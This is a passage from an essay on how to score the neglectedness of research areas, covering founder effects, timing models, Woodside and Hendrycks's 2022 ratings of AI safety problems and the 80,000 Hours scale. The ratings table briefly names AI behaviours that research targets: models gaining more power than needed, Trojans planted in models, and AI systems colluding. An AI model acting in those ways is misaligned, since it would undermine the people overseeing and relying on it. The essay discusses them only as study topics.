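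The best evidence on the direction of research comes from scientists' deaths. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose eminent scientists lived on. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while people who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6 percent more. These additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and most did not build on the dead scientist's work.

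Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a leader in that leader's subfield. Most stars did not seem to keep outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, although fewer outsiders entered when the star's close collaborators had such control. These stars were leaders rather than founders, and the researchers warn against applying the results to sciences organized differently. Still, a star's presence changed who worked in a subfield and what they built on, and part of that influence ended when the star died.

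Researchers may also extend their influence through the students they train. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) reports that scientists resemble their doctoral advisers in how they move between fields, and that the resemblance is stronger among an adviser's early students than among later ones. Some of this may be selection, because adventurous students may seek out adventurous advisers. Selection also complicates the rest of the evidence. *Charting mobility patterns in the scientific knowledge landscape* (2023) finds that researchers who range widely across topics tend to publish in fields at an earlier stage. Some pioneers may therefore have been influential because of their personal traits, and an ordinary researcher who arrives equally early may not have the same influence.

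### When to do early work

A newcomer to a young field has more influence but also knows less about what the field will need. Toby Ord calls this limited foresight "nearsightedness" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Someone who spends a decade on the safety of one kind of AI may later learn that another kind mattered more, or that industry would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done decades ahead could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

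Some work is more valuable when done early. Ord's examples include correcting a movement's course, improving people's skills and recruiting others, and he suggests that an early hour of recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of later work. Research that has to proceed in stages also benefits from an early start. He also sees value in early technical research when it gives a subject enough academic credibility to attract mainstream researchers, because its main product is then the field's growth. On this view, someone hoping for a founder effect should choose projects for what they lead others to do, even if the results soon become obsolete.

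Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put the trade-off into two models. He compared safety work for a world in which human-level AI arrives within 20 years with work for a world in which it arrives 20 to 70 years away. The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. The value of an extra unit of work is then proportional to

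p × n/r

where p is the probability of facing the problem, n is how relevant present work will turn out to be, and r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. The second model assumes that attention feeds on itself, so that adding 1 percent to the work done so far adds 1 percent to all later totals. Value is then proportional to p/h, where h is the work done so far.

He collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. In the first model, these estimates make work on the early scenario about three times as valuable as work on the late one. In the second model, where the late problem had received three times as much work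 so far, work on the late scenario is about one and a half times as valuable. The estimates varied widely, and combining the most extreme ones in the first model makes early work anywhere from 0.12 to 153 times as valuable as late work. The results are therefore weak evidence about AI, but the difference between r and h is useful for scoring neglectedness.

Suppose a newcomer is choosing between two areas that are equally important and to which present work is equally relevant. Area C has received 100 person-years of work and will have received 10,000 by the time the world needs its results. Area D has received 1,000 and will have received 2,000. If her work does not attract anyone else, she does five times as much good in D, because C will end up with five times as much work. If her work attracts more in proportion, so that adding 1% to an area now adds 1% to its final total, she does ten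 times as much good in C, because C is now a tenth the size of D. She cannot tell which assumption is right by counting the people in each area today.

The time available also matters, since new fields take years to grow. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), a Forethought essay, Ord gives AI governance as an example. When the political scientist Allan Dafoe described the field he was trying to found, about ten years earlier, Ord did not know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord estimated a 20 percent chance that AI would transform the world within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80 percent of its value. He also thought direct work is more valuable now because AI safety and governance are probably more neglected than they will be later. In some cases he expected this to matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

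### Risks of joining a very small field

The logarithmic curve is steepest, and least reliable, where an area is almost empty. A lone researcher has nobody to check her proofs, review her papers or hire her students. If an area needs a minimum number of people before it can function, returns increase up to that number, so the third person to join may achieve less than the thirtieth.

Research on university groups supports this to some extent. In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) argue that a group's quality depends more on how its members interact than on their average ability. A third member adds two possible partnerships as well as her own work, and a sixth member adds five partnerships. They conclude that small groups must try to reach a critical mass, and that a discipline does better when medium-sized groups get support ahead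 of large ones. *Statistics of statisticians* (2011) distinguishes a lower threshold, below which a group may not last, from an upper one, above which quality rises more slowly with size.

But a group is not the same as a research area, since two people who study accountability may have plenty of colleagues nearby who can check their work. *Academic research groups* (2015) also reports that several citation analyses found no evidence for the traditional idea of a critical mass, a size below which research is poor. Quality may also affect size, because good groups attract people and money.

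Whole subfields show little sign of strong increasing returns to size. Dong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, compared the numbers of authors and papers in hundreds of subfields. A subfield with twice as many authors had about 2.5 percent more papers per author in physics, 5 percent more in mathematics and less than 1 percent more in economics. The advantage disappeared when they counted an author again for every paper she appeared on. The study covered subfields established enough to have their own classification codes, so it provides little evidence about areas with five or ten people. It also measures output by number of papers, which may become less valuable as a subfield grows.

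A small area may also disappear, ending its founders' influence. The common assumption that most young fields die is hard to check, because a failed field may never acquire a name that anyone can search for. *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015) suggests one possible warning sign. In the research behind it, the number of links between co-authors grew faster than the number of authors in every field except cold fusion, where the two grew at the same rate.

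Failed fields matter because most evidence for founder effects comes from successful ones. Newman could measure the advantage of the first network theorists only because thousands of papers followed theirs. If early entrants to a successful field have ten times the influence of later ones, but only one young field in ten succeeds, then entering a young field has no expected advantage over joining a successful one later. Researchers who can partly predict which fields will succeed can do better than that average.

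Early influence can also do harm. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* recounts how early AI researchers concentrated on manipulating symbols according to rules, which the first computers did well. For decades, their successes drew interest and money away from neural networks, which are now the basis of the leading AI systems. The founders' methods worked on the problems they had, but founders have the most power to frame a field when the least is known about which framing will last. If the first benchmark for the bed-lifting robots rewards speed, every capable person who joins will help make them faster, and patients may be worse off than if the field had started later.

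### Absolute size, shortfall or both

The right measure depends on what the scorer wants to find out:

| Question | What to measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How much will one more person's own work add? | All the work the area will have received by the time the problem needs a solution | How important the problem is |
| How much more work does the area need? | The shortfall | How much difference one person makes |
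| How much can one person shape what others do later? | The area's present size and expected growth | Whether the area survives, and whether the influence is good |

A funder planning a large program should start with the shortfall, because the program may be big enough to change it. A student choosing a thesis will make almost no difference to a shortfall of 45,000 people, so she should give more weight to absolute size, as long as the area still has useful work left.

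When scorers report both numbers, readers can see why an area ranks where it does. Accountability scores high because it is a small area with a large unmet need. Human-robot interaction also has a large unmet need but is no longer small, so it better suits someone who wants to help bring about the migration Critch hopes for than someone who wants to set the direction of a new field. Critch's published score of 4 falls between the two cases and doesn't quite fit either.

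Founder effects may deserve their own score, since they depend on facts that neither number includes. Suppose an area of 20 people has a one in four chance of growing to 2,000, and a newcomer's early choices would raise the value of everyone's later work by 0.1 percent. Her influence is worth two full-time researchers if the area grows, or half of one in expectation. If there is also a one in three chance that her choices lower the value of the later work by 0.1 percent instead, her expected influence falls to a sixth of a researcher. It becomes negative if the chance of harm exceeds one half.

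A neglect score cannot show this, because the area has 20 people and the same unmet need in every version of the example. It also counts each newcomer as one person, although someone who plans to write the area's first textbook or build its first benchmark has a much better chance of a founder effect than someone who will publish two papers and leave.

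## Three-level ratings of AI safety problems in 2022

About a year and a half after Critch published his scores, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, rated twelve AI safety problems on importance, neglectedness and tractability, giving each problem one to three dots per factor. Dan Hendrycks was then a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The list was the fifth post in his series with Thomas Woodside on what they called pragmatic AI safety. Like Critch, they cared about existential risk. Several of their problems overlap with his areas, so readers can see how far informed scorers agree.

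Woodside and Hendrycks included only AI safety problems that researchers can study through experiments on machine learning systems without causing "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, explain the concern using the example of a researcher who wants to improve some measure of safety. She can find a technique that improves only that measure, or build a smarter model that does better on everything, including safety. The smarter model may also be better at causing harm, so the overall effect of building it on risk is unclear. They advise researchers to measure effects on both safety and general capabilities, for example by checking whether a method for detecting unusual images also makes the model better at ordinary image recognition.

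This rule determined the scope of many problems on the list. The list includes honesty, meaning that a model outputs only what it holds to be true, but not truthfulness, because one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate about everything. The rule also excludes learning what people prefer in everyday tasks, since people prefer smarter models. Agent foundations, which Critch rated the most neglected area, is also left off the list because it is mostly theory.

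| Problem | What researchers would try to do | Neglectedness (dots) | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness | Get AI systems to avoid gaining more power than they need | 3 | "Just a handful of people" |
| Honest AI | Get models to output only what they hold to be true | 3 | The area is new |
| Moral decision-making | Get models to understand ethical theories and behave ethically | 3 | "A handful of people" |
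| Automated moral philosophy | Build systems that can do original moral philosophy | 3 | Nobody works on it |
| Cyberdefense | Use machine learning to protect computers from attack | 3 | Security researchers lack computing power |
| Improving epistemics | Use machine learning to help political leaders forecast and decide | 3 | Few people care about expert forecasting, let alone machine learning for it |
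| Cooperative AI | Reduce failures of cooperation among AI systems and people | 3 | Few researchers |
| Anomaly detection | Spot unusual events, inputs or behavior | 2 | Many researchers, but the top paper has only somewhat more than 1,000 citations |
| Trojans | Find hidden behavior planted in a model | 2 | The field is five years old, with much left to do |
| Adversarial robustness | Make systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them | 1 | Numerous researchers; one paper has more than 10,000 citations |
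| Interpretable uncertainty | Get models to express accurately and clearly how sure they are | 1 | Perhaps three times as many people as anomaly detection |
| Transparency | Make the inner workings of models understandable | 1 | A large community and tens of millions of dollars from DARPA, the US military's research agency |

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the same ratings in a table that month, and called them rough estimates that would probably change.

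### How they assigned the dots

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) had used the same three levels nine months earlier, with a rule for each. A problem gets one dot if it is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, two if it receives some attention there or if adjacent problems are hardly neglected, and three if few related papers consistently appear. These rules make the score input-based, whereas Critch's is shortfall-based. The 2022 list doesn't repeat the rules, but most of its evidence concerns how many people work on a problem.

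Some of the evidence doesn't directly show how many people work on a problem. A shortage of computing power may hold cyberdefense back, but it doesn't show that few people work on it, and Woodside and Hendrycks cite existing research on finding software flaws and detecting intruders. Their remark that much remains to be done on Trojans describes unfinished work rather than the number of people doing it. The citation counts compare only the most famous papers, and Newman's work on first movers suggests that such papers can owe much of their lead to being early. The 2021 rule for one dot would require interpretable uncertainty to be among the ten most researched topics, but Woodside and Hendrycks don't claim that it is.

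They also had a stake in some of the ratings, because they belonged to two of the small groups they were counting. They were developing penalties and limits on power for AI systems, and tests of how well models forecast geopolitical events. This work probably made them better informed about who else was working on those problems, but it also gave them a reason to want more people to join.

Woodside and Hendrycks rate problems, so they can include one that nobody has taken up, such as automated moral philosophy. Critch's table could not have included it, because he scored only areas where groups already work. The drawback of rating problems is that a newcomer can learn little from the rating about whether they would find colleagues, data or an agreed way to measure progress.

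### Comparison with Critch's scores

Four of Critch's areas have a rough counterpart on the list. To compare the two scales, one can divide Critch's into equal thirds and count the lowest third as one dot. The conversion is arbitrary, but it shows where the gaps are large. The estimates for 2022 assume that his scores fall in a straight line between 2020 and 2030.

| Critch's area | His 2020 score | Estimate for 2022 | Estimate in dots | Nearest problem on the 2022 list | Its dots |
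|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 5.2 | 2 | Transparency | 1 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 3 | 2.6 | 1 | Adversarial robustness | 1 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 4 | 3.2 | 1 | Cooperative AI | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Moral decision-making | 3 |

The difference in date explains little of the gap. It lowers each of Critch's scores by less than a point, and it widens the gap for cooperative AI and moral decision-making.

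For interpretability, the definition of neglect matters most. Woodside and Hendrycks describe transparency as an area that has plenty of people and money but has made little progress. Its researchers had missed goals they set themselves, such as finding a special function that another person had planted in a model. Woodside and Hendrycks also dismiss nearly all the work on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision. People who make saliency maps count toward an input-based score even if their work is bad, but not toward a score based on progress. Critch could therefore accept all the facts Woodside and Hendrycks report and still call the area neglected. They record its lack of progress under tractability, where they give it one dot.

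How the area is defined may also matter. Research on honest AI can involve examining a model's internals to find what it represents as true, and research on Trojans involves searching for hidden functions. Critch might count both as interpretability. Transparency has one dot, Trojans two and honest AI three, and their average of two matches Critch's converted score.

They may still disagree about the area's prospects, but it's unclear from their texts. Critch expected companies to make a great deal of progress by 2030, but he doesn't score tractability. Woodside and Hendrycks list the objection that models have been getting more opaque for years and that researchers are unlikely to reverse the trend. However, they say they don't necessarily share the objections they list, and they offer no forecast for 2030.

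The matching scores for robustness are partly a coincidence, since Critch scored robustness to changing conditions and Woodside and Hendrycks scored robustness to attackers. The 2021 list has a closer match, robustness to rare and extreme events, which has two dots. Critch thought commercial incentives would take care of robustness, while Hendrycks and colleagues argued there that incentives make systems only partly robust, because companies tend not to design for events outside past experience. For example, a carmaker has to sell cars that recognize a tilted stop sign, but it may never prepare for a disaster that nobody has seen. Critch doesn't discuss such events separately, so he might agree about them.

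For multi-agent reinforcement learning and cooperative AI, the gap comes mainly from how the area is defined. The one reader who commented on the list pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, and that a review of the field lists learning to cooperate as one of four groups of recent research. If even a tenth of those papers were about cooperation, that would be nearly 1,000 in a year, which is hard to reconcile with "few researchers". But Woodside and Hendrycks define the area narrowly, excluding the usual work on communication between people and robots and warning against research that simply makes agents better at games. They prefer to give agents a lasting disposition to cooperate, for example by helping strangers and returning favors, and they want to avoid teaching AI systems to collude. Nobody has counted the papers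 that fit this description, so the commenter and the list could both be right. Critch also singled out a small part of the larger field as the most useful, and he might well have given that part a higher neglect score.

Woodside and Hendrycks deliberately separate moral decision-making from preference learning. They contrast learning which films or summaries people like with modeling goods such as friendship and knowledge, and moral considerations such as impartiality. Critch gave preference learning a score of 1 because the advertising industry is interested in people's tastes, but that interest gives companies little reason to study moral theory. The boundary between moral decision-making and other areas is less clear. One moral decision-making project is an automated "moral parliament", in which software agents reach decisions that reflect the ethical beliefs of several groups. In Critch's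 table, this might count as computational social choice, which he scored 5.

Critch and Hendrycks co-wrote a 2021 paper on aligning AI with shared human values, so when they agree, that is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

### Neglected parts of crowded areas

Hendrycks's earlier ratings show how much a rating depends on where the boundaries between problems are drawn. In 2021 he and his coauthors treated getting models to state accurate probabilities and getting them to be honest as one problem, and gave it two dots. In 2022 the work on probabilities became part of interpretable uncertainty, with one dot, and honest AI became a separate problem with three. The rating for honesty therefore rose by a dot in nine months, which could have happened even if nobody had entered or left the field.

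The combined rating is odd because an area that includes all the research on probabilities has at least as many people as that research alone. If research on probabilities should get one dot, so should the combined area. Either the 2021 rating was closer to an average of the two parts than to a measure of the whole, or research on probabilities became much more crowded in nine months.

Woodside and Hendrycks deal with this problem by rating an area as a whole and then naming in the text the neglected parts that the rating doesn't show. Adversarial robustness gets one dot, but they note that few people study attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance, or robustness in very large models, which academics lack the computing power to study. Within anomaly detection, they consider the more neglected topics to be text and adversaries who try to evade the detector. Within interpretable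 uncertainty, they point to models that give conditional forecasts in words, such as a 60 percent chance of one event if another happens and 25 percent if it doesn't.

A scorer can make almost any crowded area look neglected by dividing it finely enough. For example, a thousand people may study how to defend image recognition against attack, while only two study attacks on images of bicycles. If the usual defenses work just as well for bicycles, a third person there adds almost nothing. The 2021 rules limit this problem by giving only two dots to a research problem whose neighbors are hardly neglected. Applying this rule strictly would probably lower cooperative AI from three dots to two, because it borders on multi-agent reinforcement learning. Honest AI might also lose a dot, because it borders on interpretable uncertainty.

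The rule about neighbors makes sense if researchers can move easily between problems. Woodside and Hendrycks expected honest AI to become less neglected soon, because the idea of faithful outputs is "a very easy sell" to machine learning researchers. A problem that requires unusual training may stay neglected even if many researchers work on neighboring problems. They give the example of moral decision-making, where good work benefits from a course or two in ethics, which few machine learning researchers have taken.

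### What three levels lose and gain

A three-level scale leaves many problems tied. Seven of the twelve problems have the top rating for neglectedness, and 25 of the 66 possible pairs are ties. Critch's 2020 scores have only 3 ties among 45 pairs. The levels also cover very unequal ranges. Woodside and Hendrycks estimated that interpretable uncertainty had about three times as many people working on it as anomaly detection, which was enough to give it one dot instead of two, but a problem with no researchers and a problem with a handful both get three dots.

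Woodside and Hendrycks don't combine their three ratings, but multiplying them would give 18 for power-averseness, honest AI, moral decision-making and cyberdefense, and 3 for transparency, the lowest product. One more dot for transparency's neglectedness would double its product to 6, so an error near the boundary between two levels can have a large effect. Raising Critch's neglect score for interpretability from 6 to 7 raises its product by only a sixth.

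Adding the dots may be more sensible, since each dot seems to stand for a multiple of the number of people. The same four problems still tie for first, with 8 dots each, and transparency ties for last with interpretable uncertainty, at 5. Critch's scores rank interpretability second among his ten areas for 2020. A student choosing a topic would draw nearly opposite conclusions about the area from the two rankings, even though both rate its value to safety very highly.

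The finer scale would be better if scorers could reliably tell a 5 from a 6, but Critch gives no rule for doing so. The rules for the three levels are vague in places, but ratings based on them are much easier to check. For example, an outsider could sort a year's conference papers by topic and see whether adversarial robustness was in the top ten.

A rule that anyone can check still leaves room for judgement. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* gives two dots to helping institutions make informed decisions, while the 2022 list gives three to the closest counterpart, improving epistemics. The 2022 description focuses on political leaders, which may explain the extra dot, but neither text discusses the change.

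Ties can also help spread researchers across problems. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that if everyone followed the same ratings, neglected problems would suddenly become overcrowded. If 70 newcomers all chose the top area in a strict ranking, a handful of researchers would have to absorb all of them. If seven problems were tied at the top, the newcomers could choose among them based on skill and interest, and each problem might gain ten.

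## The 80,000 Hours scale based on spending and staff

80,000 Hours ties each score on its scale to a sum of money or a number of staff, whereas Woodside and Hendrycks counted people loosely. Two scorers who agree about the budget will therefore also agree about the score. Its designers wanted to compare whole problems, such as global health and factory farming, but the scale can also be applied to a research area.

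### One formula, three scores

Written out in full, the framework's product of three ratios is:

good done / extra unit = (good done / share of the problem solved) × (share solved / percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources / extra unit)

The three ratios are scale, solvability and neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels "share solved" and "percentage increase", which each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and leaves good done per extra unit.

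Solvability was originally a qualitative rating. 80,000 Hours redefined it in 2017 as the share of a problem that would be solved by doubling the resources devoted to it, and said that this made the model "mathematically clean", though solvability remained difficult to score.

Suppose that solving a problem would save 100 million years of healthy life annually, roughly what 80,000 Hours expects from a cure for cancer. If a hundred people already work on the problem and another hundred would solve 1 percent of it, the second hundred would save a million years of healthy life annually, or 10,000 per person.

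Problems differ so widely that 80,000 Hours makes every two points stand for a factor of ten, so each score is twice the base-10 logarithm of the quantity it measures, plus a constant. Adding the scores amounts to multiplying the quantities, because log(ABC) = log A + log B + log C. In the example, 100 million years gets 12 points for scale, 1 percent gets 4 for solvability, and 100 staff gets 8 for neglectedness. The total is 24, which the framework's conversion table equates with 10,000 years of healthy life per extra person.

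The average of 10,000 years understates what the first of the hundred newcomers adds by about 30 percent, because on a logarithmic curve the last newcomer achieves half as much as the first. This does not affect a ranking, because the error is the same for every problem with logarithmic returns.

These are the levels for neglectedness:

| Score | Full-time staff | Direct spending per year | Active supporters |
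|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | At most 1 | At most $100,000 | At most 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100 | $10 million | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | $100 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10 billion | 100 million |
| 0 | 1 million | $100 billion | 1 billion |

For amounts between the rows, the spending score is 2 × (11 − log₁₀(annual spending in dollars)). The columns imply that one full-time worker counts as much as $100,000 a year or a thousand supporters.

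The framework's example compares global health, which receives about $300 billion a year, with efforts against factory farming, which receive under $100 million. The ratio is at least 3,000, so the formula gives a gap of about 7 points (2 × log₁₀(3,000)). The table gives a gap of only 6, with factory farming at 6 and global health at 0, because $300 billion lies beyond its last row. The formula would give global health −1.

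The example's funding figure for factory farming is out of date. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its current career guide, puts philanthropic funding for ending factory farming at about $400 million a year, which lowers the score from 6 to 4.8. If global health still received $300 billion, the gap would be about 5.8 points. A fourfold increase in funding lowers a problem's score by only 1.2 points, so fairly large errors in the count have a small effect. A scorer who missed half the money would be off by 0.6 points.

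### Rules for counting

Since 2017, 80,000 Hours has counted only resources that people commit intending to solve the problem. It used to count indirect effort too, but found this impractical. Indirect effort can matter a lot, since most progress on preventing ageing probably comes from biomedical researchers who are working on something else.

It argues that the solvability score corrects for the omission. Suppose $10 million a year goes to research aimed at ageing, and another $990 million goes to other biomedical research that helps as much per dollar. Counting only the direct spending gives a neglectedness score of 8, and counting the full $1 billion gives 4. But doubling the direct spending raises the total spending by only 1 percent, so it solves about a seventieth as much of the problem as doubling everything would, which lowers the solvability score by 3.7 points. When neglectedness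 and solvability are added together, the two methods differ by only 0.3 points. The correction works only if the scorer remembers to make it, and the neglectedness score of 8 is badly misleading on its own.

When the spending and staff columns give different scores, the scorer uses the lower one, because that column contains most of the resources. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, and scores it 4. But $10 billion scores 2 in its own table, so the example appears to be wrong. The rule also treats money and people as interchangeable. If a problem has plenty of money but hardly anyone qualified to spend it, one more qualified person may be worth far more than a score of 2 would imply. Someone who thinks progress depends equally on both could average the two columns, which happens to give 4 here.

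Scorers should also assume that a problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise, since some group is usually working on even an obscure problem. In practice, this caps most scores at 10. It also avoids infinite scores, since 1/R is infinite when nobody is working on a problem. For example, Woodside and Hendrycks found nobody working on automated moral philosophy, which would get a 10.

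Future effort is harder to score, because 80,000 Hours has no general method for problems that will attract much more work later. It suggests that scorers try to consider where resources are heading. An area that receives $10 million today and $1 billion a year by the time it matters could reasonably get anything from 8 to 4. The rules don't address past effort. The table uses annual spending, so a problem that has received $10 million a year for fifty years gets the same score as one that received its first $10 million this year, even though people have had decades to take the best opportunities in the older one.

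### How large a gap matters

80,000 Hours had "a reasonable level of confidence" in a ranking when two problems' total scores for scale, neglectedness and solvability differed by 4 points or more, and treated a difference of 3 or less as a close call. Four points is a factor of 100 and three points a factor of about 32, so the margin is very wide. The seven-point gap between factory farming and global health is only in neglectedness, so differences in scale and solvability could cancel it.

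For a rough calculation of what the margin implies, suppose a scorer's estimate of each factor is typically off by 1 point (about three times too high or too low), and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The difference between two totals involves six such errors, so it is typically off by about 2.4 points. With no other evidence, a problem that leads by 4 points would then have about a 95 percent chance of really being better, and one that leads by 3 would have an 89 percent chance. Few people would consider 89 percent a close call, so 80,000 Hours presumably expects larger errors. If each factor is typically off by 2 points, the chances fall to 79 and 73 percent.

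Readers may add between 0 and 4 points for personal fit, with 4 for a problem to which they are exceptionally well suited and 0 for one they could not bring themselves to work on. The difference between the best and worst fit therefore affects the total score as much as a hundredfold difference in staffing between two areas.

EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* describes the 2016 list of ten areas, on which risks from AI came out over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, a gap of more than 6 points in total score. Neglectedness did not always contribute much to such gaps. In *Seeking explanations of comparative rankings in 80k*, OmariZi asked why factory farming ranked below AI, and a reply pointed out that the two had similar ratings for neglectedness and solvability. The difference came from scale, on which AI was rated 100 to 1,000 times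 larger because of its possible effects on human survival and the distant future. Counting would not settle that judgement, which depends heavily on values.

80,000 Hours also did not take the widest gaps in its scores literally, which implied that some problems were 10,000 times better to work on than others. A very high score might be a mistake, and work on a problem that seems unimportant can turn out to be unexpectedly useful. In its current list, 80,000 Hours estimates that the most pressing problems are 100 to 1,000 times better to work on than familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

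### The end of the published scores

80,000 Hours no longer publishes numerical scores for problems. Arden, its website director, explained why in a reply to *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. Arden said that the estimates behind the scores didn't determine the organization's views, and that the scores looked more precise than they were. Instead, Arden surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, started from the previous list, and made a judgement call without formal voting. A reader suggested scoring the factors that did determine the organization's views. Arden wasn't sure this deserved priority, and guessed that the new scores would still look misleadingly precise.

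80,000 Hours still favors problems that are large, neglected and solvable. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it announced a more unified ranking in place of separate categories and removed "meta" problems, such as research into global priorities, because they were hard to rank against the problems they are meant to help solve. It warns that the list's order is almost certainly wrong in places. The list still includes figures that a reader could score. Prevention of engineered pandemics gets $1–2 billion a year, about 1/500 of what climate change gets, which is a gap of 5.4 points.

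80,000 Hours dropped the totals, which were the least reliable part of the exercise. The neglectedness table suffers less from false precision because people can count spending and staff. But it measures only those two things, and critics have argued that they are often a poor guide to which area a newcomer should enter.

### Objections to neglectedness

Dividing a problem finely can make each part look neglected on this scale too. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave the example of a uniform cash transfer program in a country with a million towns of a thousand people each. Each town receives a millionth of the money, so scoring one town's transfers separately adds 12 points for neglectedness. Those transfers also do a millionth of the good, which subtracts 12 points for scale and leaves the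 total unchanged.

The reply works as long as the scorer uses the same boundary for scale and neglectedness, which is why 80,000 Hours tells scorers to assess them together. Someone who counts the whole country's poverty under scale but only one town's budget under neglectedness will be wrong by a factor of a million. The assumed minimum of $1 million also discourages dividing a problem into very small parts. If the program costs $100 billion, each town receives $100,000, but the scorer has to treat it as $1 million, which lowers the town's score by 2 points.

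Narrow problems still tend to score well for a legitimate reason. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an unusually promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours accepts that result, but warns that comparing a carefully chosen narrow problem with a broad one can mislead, and that a motivated person could exploit this. The danger is greater for research areas than for towns because results spread from one area to another, as with the defenses for images of bicycles.

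Double counting is a subtler fault. If "tractable" means only that progress is easy, an area with few people in it will seem tractable because nobody has tried the obvious things, and the scorer will count its neglectedness twice. The definition based on doubling is meant to prevent this. If two areas differ only in having 10 and 1,000 researchers, and returns are logarithmic, ten more people in the first solve the same share of the problem as a thousand more in the second, so both should get the same solvability score. A scorer who gives the smaller area 2 extra points for its untouched opportunities overrates it tenfold. She can check for this by asking how solvable each area would be if both had the same number of people.

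The definition becomes awkward when returns don't diminish. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, consider a problem on which every unit of work achieves the same amount. Doubling the work on such a problem achieves more when more people already work on it, so its solvability rises as they join. The product is still correct, because the rise in solvability exactly offsets the fall in neglectedness. But few scorers would think to call a problem more solvable because thousands of people had started working on it.

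This leads to the complaint that the score ignores how steeply returns fall, since a problem with a tenth of the resources always gets 2 extra points. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* describes the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell's grants. On that curve, each point of neglectedness adds only 0.375 of a point in marginal value. If factory farming and global health both followed it and were otherwise alike, the seven-point gap would be worth 2.6 points. The next dollar would then do about 20 times as much good against factory farming as for global health, instead of 3,000 times, and the comparison would be close.

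Defenders have two answers. The first is that logarithmic returns are a sensible default, which Cotton-Barratt has argued both for single problems of unknown difficulty and for whole fields. The second is that an accurate solvability score would correct the result anyway. On the flatter curve, doubling the resources for global health would achieve about 150 times as much as doubling those for factory farming, so global health would gain 4.3 points for solvability, reducing the seven-point gap to 2.6. The second answer is correct but little help in practice, because solvability is the hardest factor to estimate, and a scorer who could judge it that finely would hardly need the neglectedness score.

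MacAskill and colleagues suggest measuring the steepness directly. They define leverage as the progress the next unit of work would bring, divided by the average progress per unit over all the work needed to solve the problem. If a problem takes 1,000 person-years, the average person-year solves 0.1 percent of it. If the next person-year would solve 0.3 percent, leverage is 3. If every unit of work achieves the same amount, leverage is 1 however many people work on the problem. High leverage means that easy opportunities remain, which is what scorers hope to learn from neglectedness. Researchers can rarely calculate leverage, though, because they seldom know how much work an open problem will take in total.

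In some areas, returns to additional resources rise before they fall. In the discussion of neglected solutions, another commenter argued that research on economic policy or energy technology is practically worthless until somebody can use it at scale. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns may increase in very small areas. For all-or-nothing problems, it uses expected value, so a 10 percent chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. A scorer can therefore give a malaria vaccine credit before it exists, but somebody still has to estimate the chance of success.

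An area may also be neglected for good reason. The solvability score is supposed to account for this, and 80,000 Hours suggests questions scorers can also ask. Would markets, governments or other people trying to do good be expected to solve the problem? Is the research new, or does it fall between two disciplines, where academics are most likely to overlook it? If the newcomer stays away, will somebody else do the work? An area that companies have a strong incentive to fund but do not deserves more suspicion than one whose benefits go to people who cannot pay.

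The most reassuring explanation for an area's neglect is that other people value the outcome less. By one rule of thumb that 80,000 Hours cites, someone who cares about a problem X times as much as the average person should expect to have X times as much impact, by her own standards, from working on it. Caring a hundred times as much would be worth 4 points. The rule applies only if other people stay away because they don't value the outcome. If they stay away because the work looks hopeless, early work still has some value as exploration, because an untried problem could turn out to be easier than it looks.

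### Neglected solutions to crowded problems

*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues that scorers should count the resources going to each solution rather than to the problem as a whole. Governments and charities spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes toward feeding people if a nuclear winter happens, for instance by developing foods that grow without sunlight. A scorer who looked only at the total would miss how neglected this solution is.

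Global health, for example, scores below the bottom of the neglectedness scale but contains some of the best-documented opportunities in philanthropy. In data that 80,000 Hours cites on health treatments in poor countries, the best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. The original analysis overstated the very best result, but the top treatments stayed well ahead after corrections. A factor of 60 equals 3.6 points, nearly the difference in scores at which 80,000 Hours trusts a ranking of problems.

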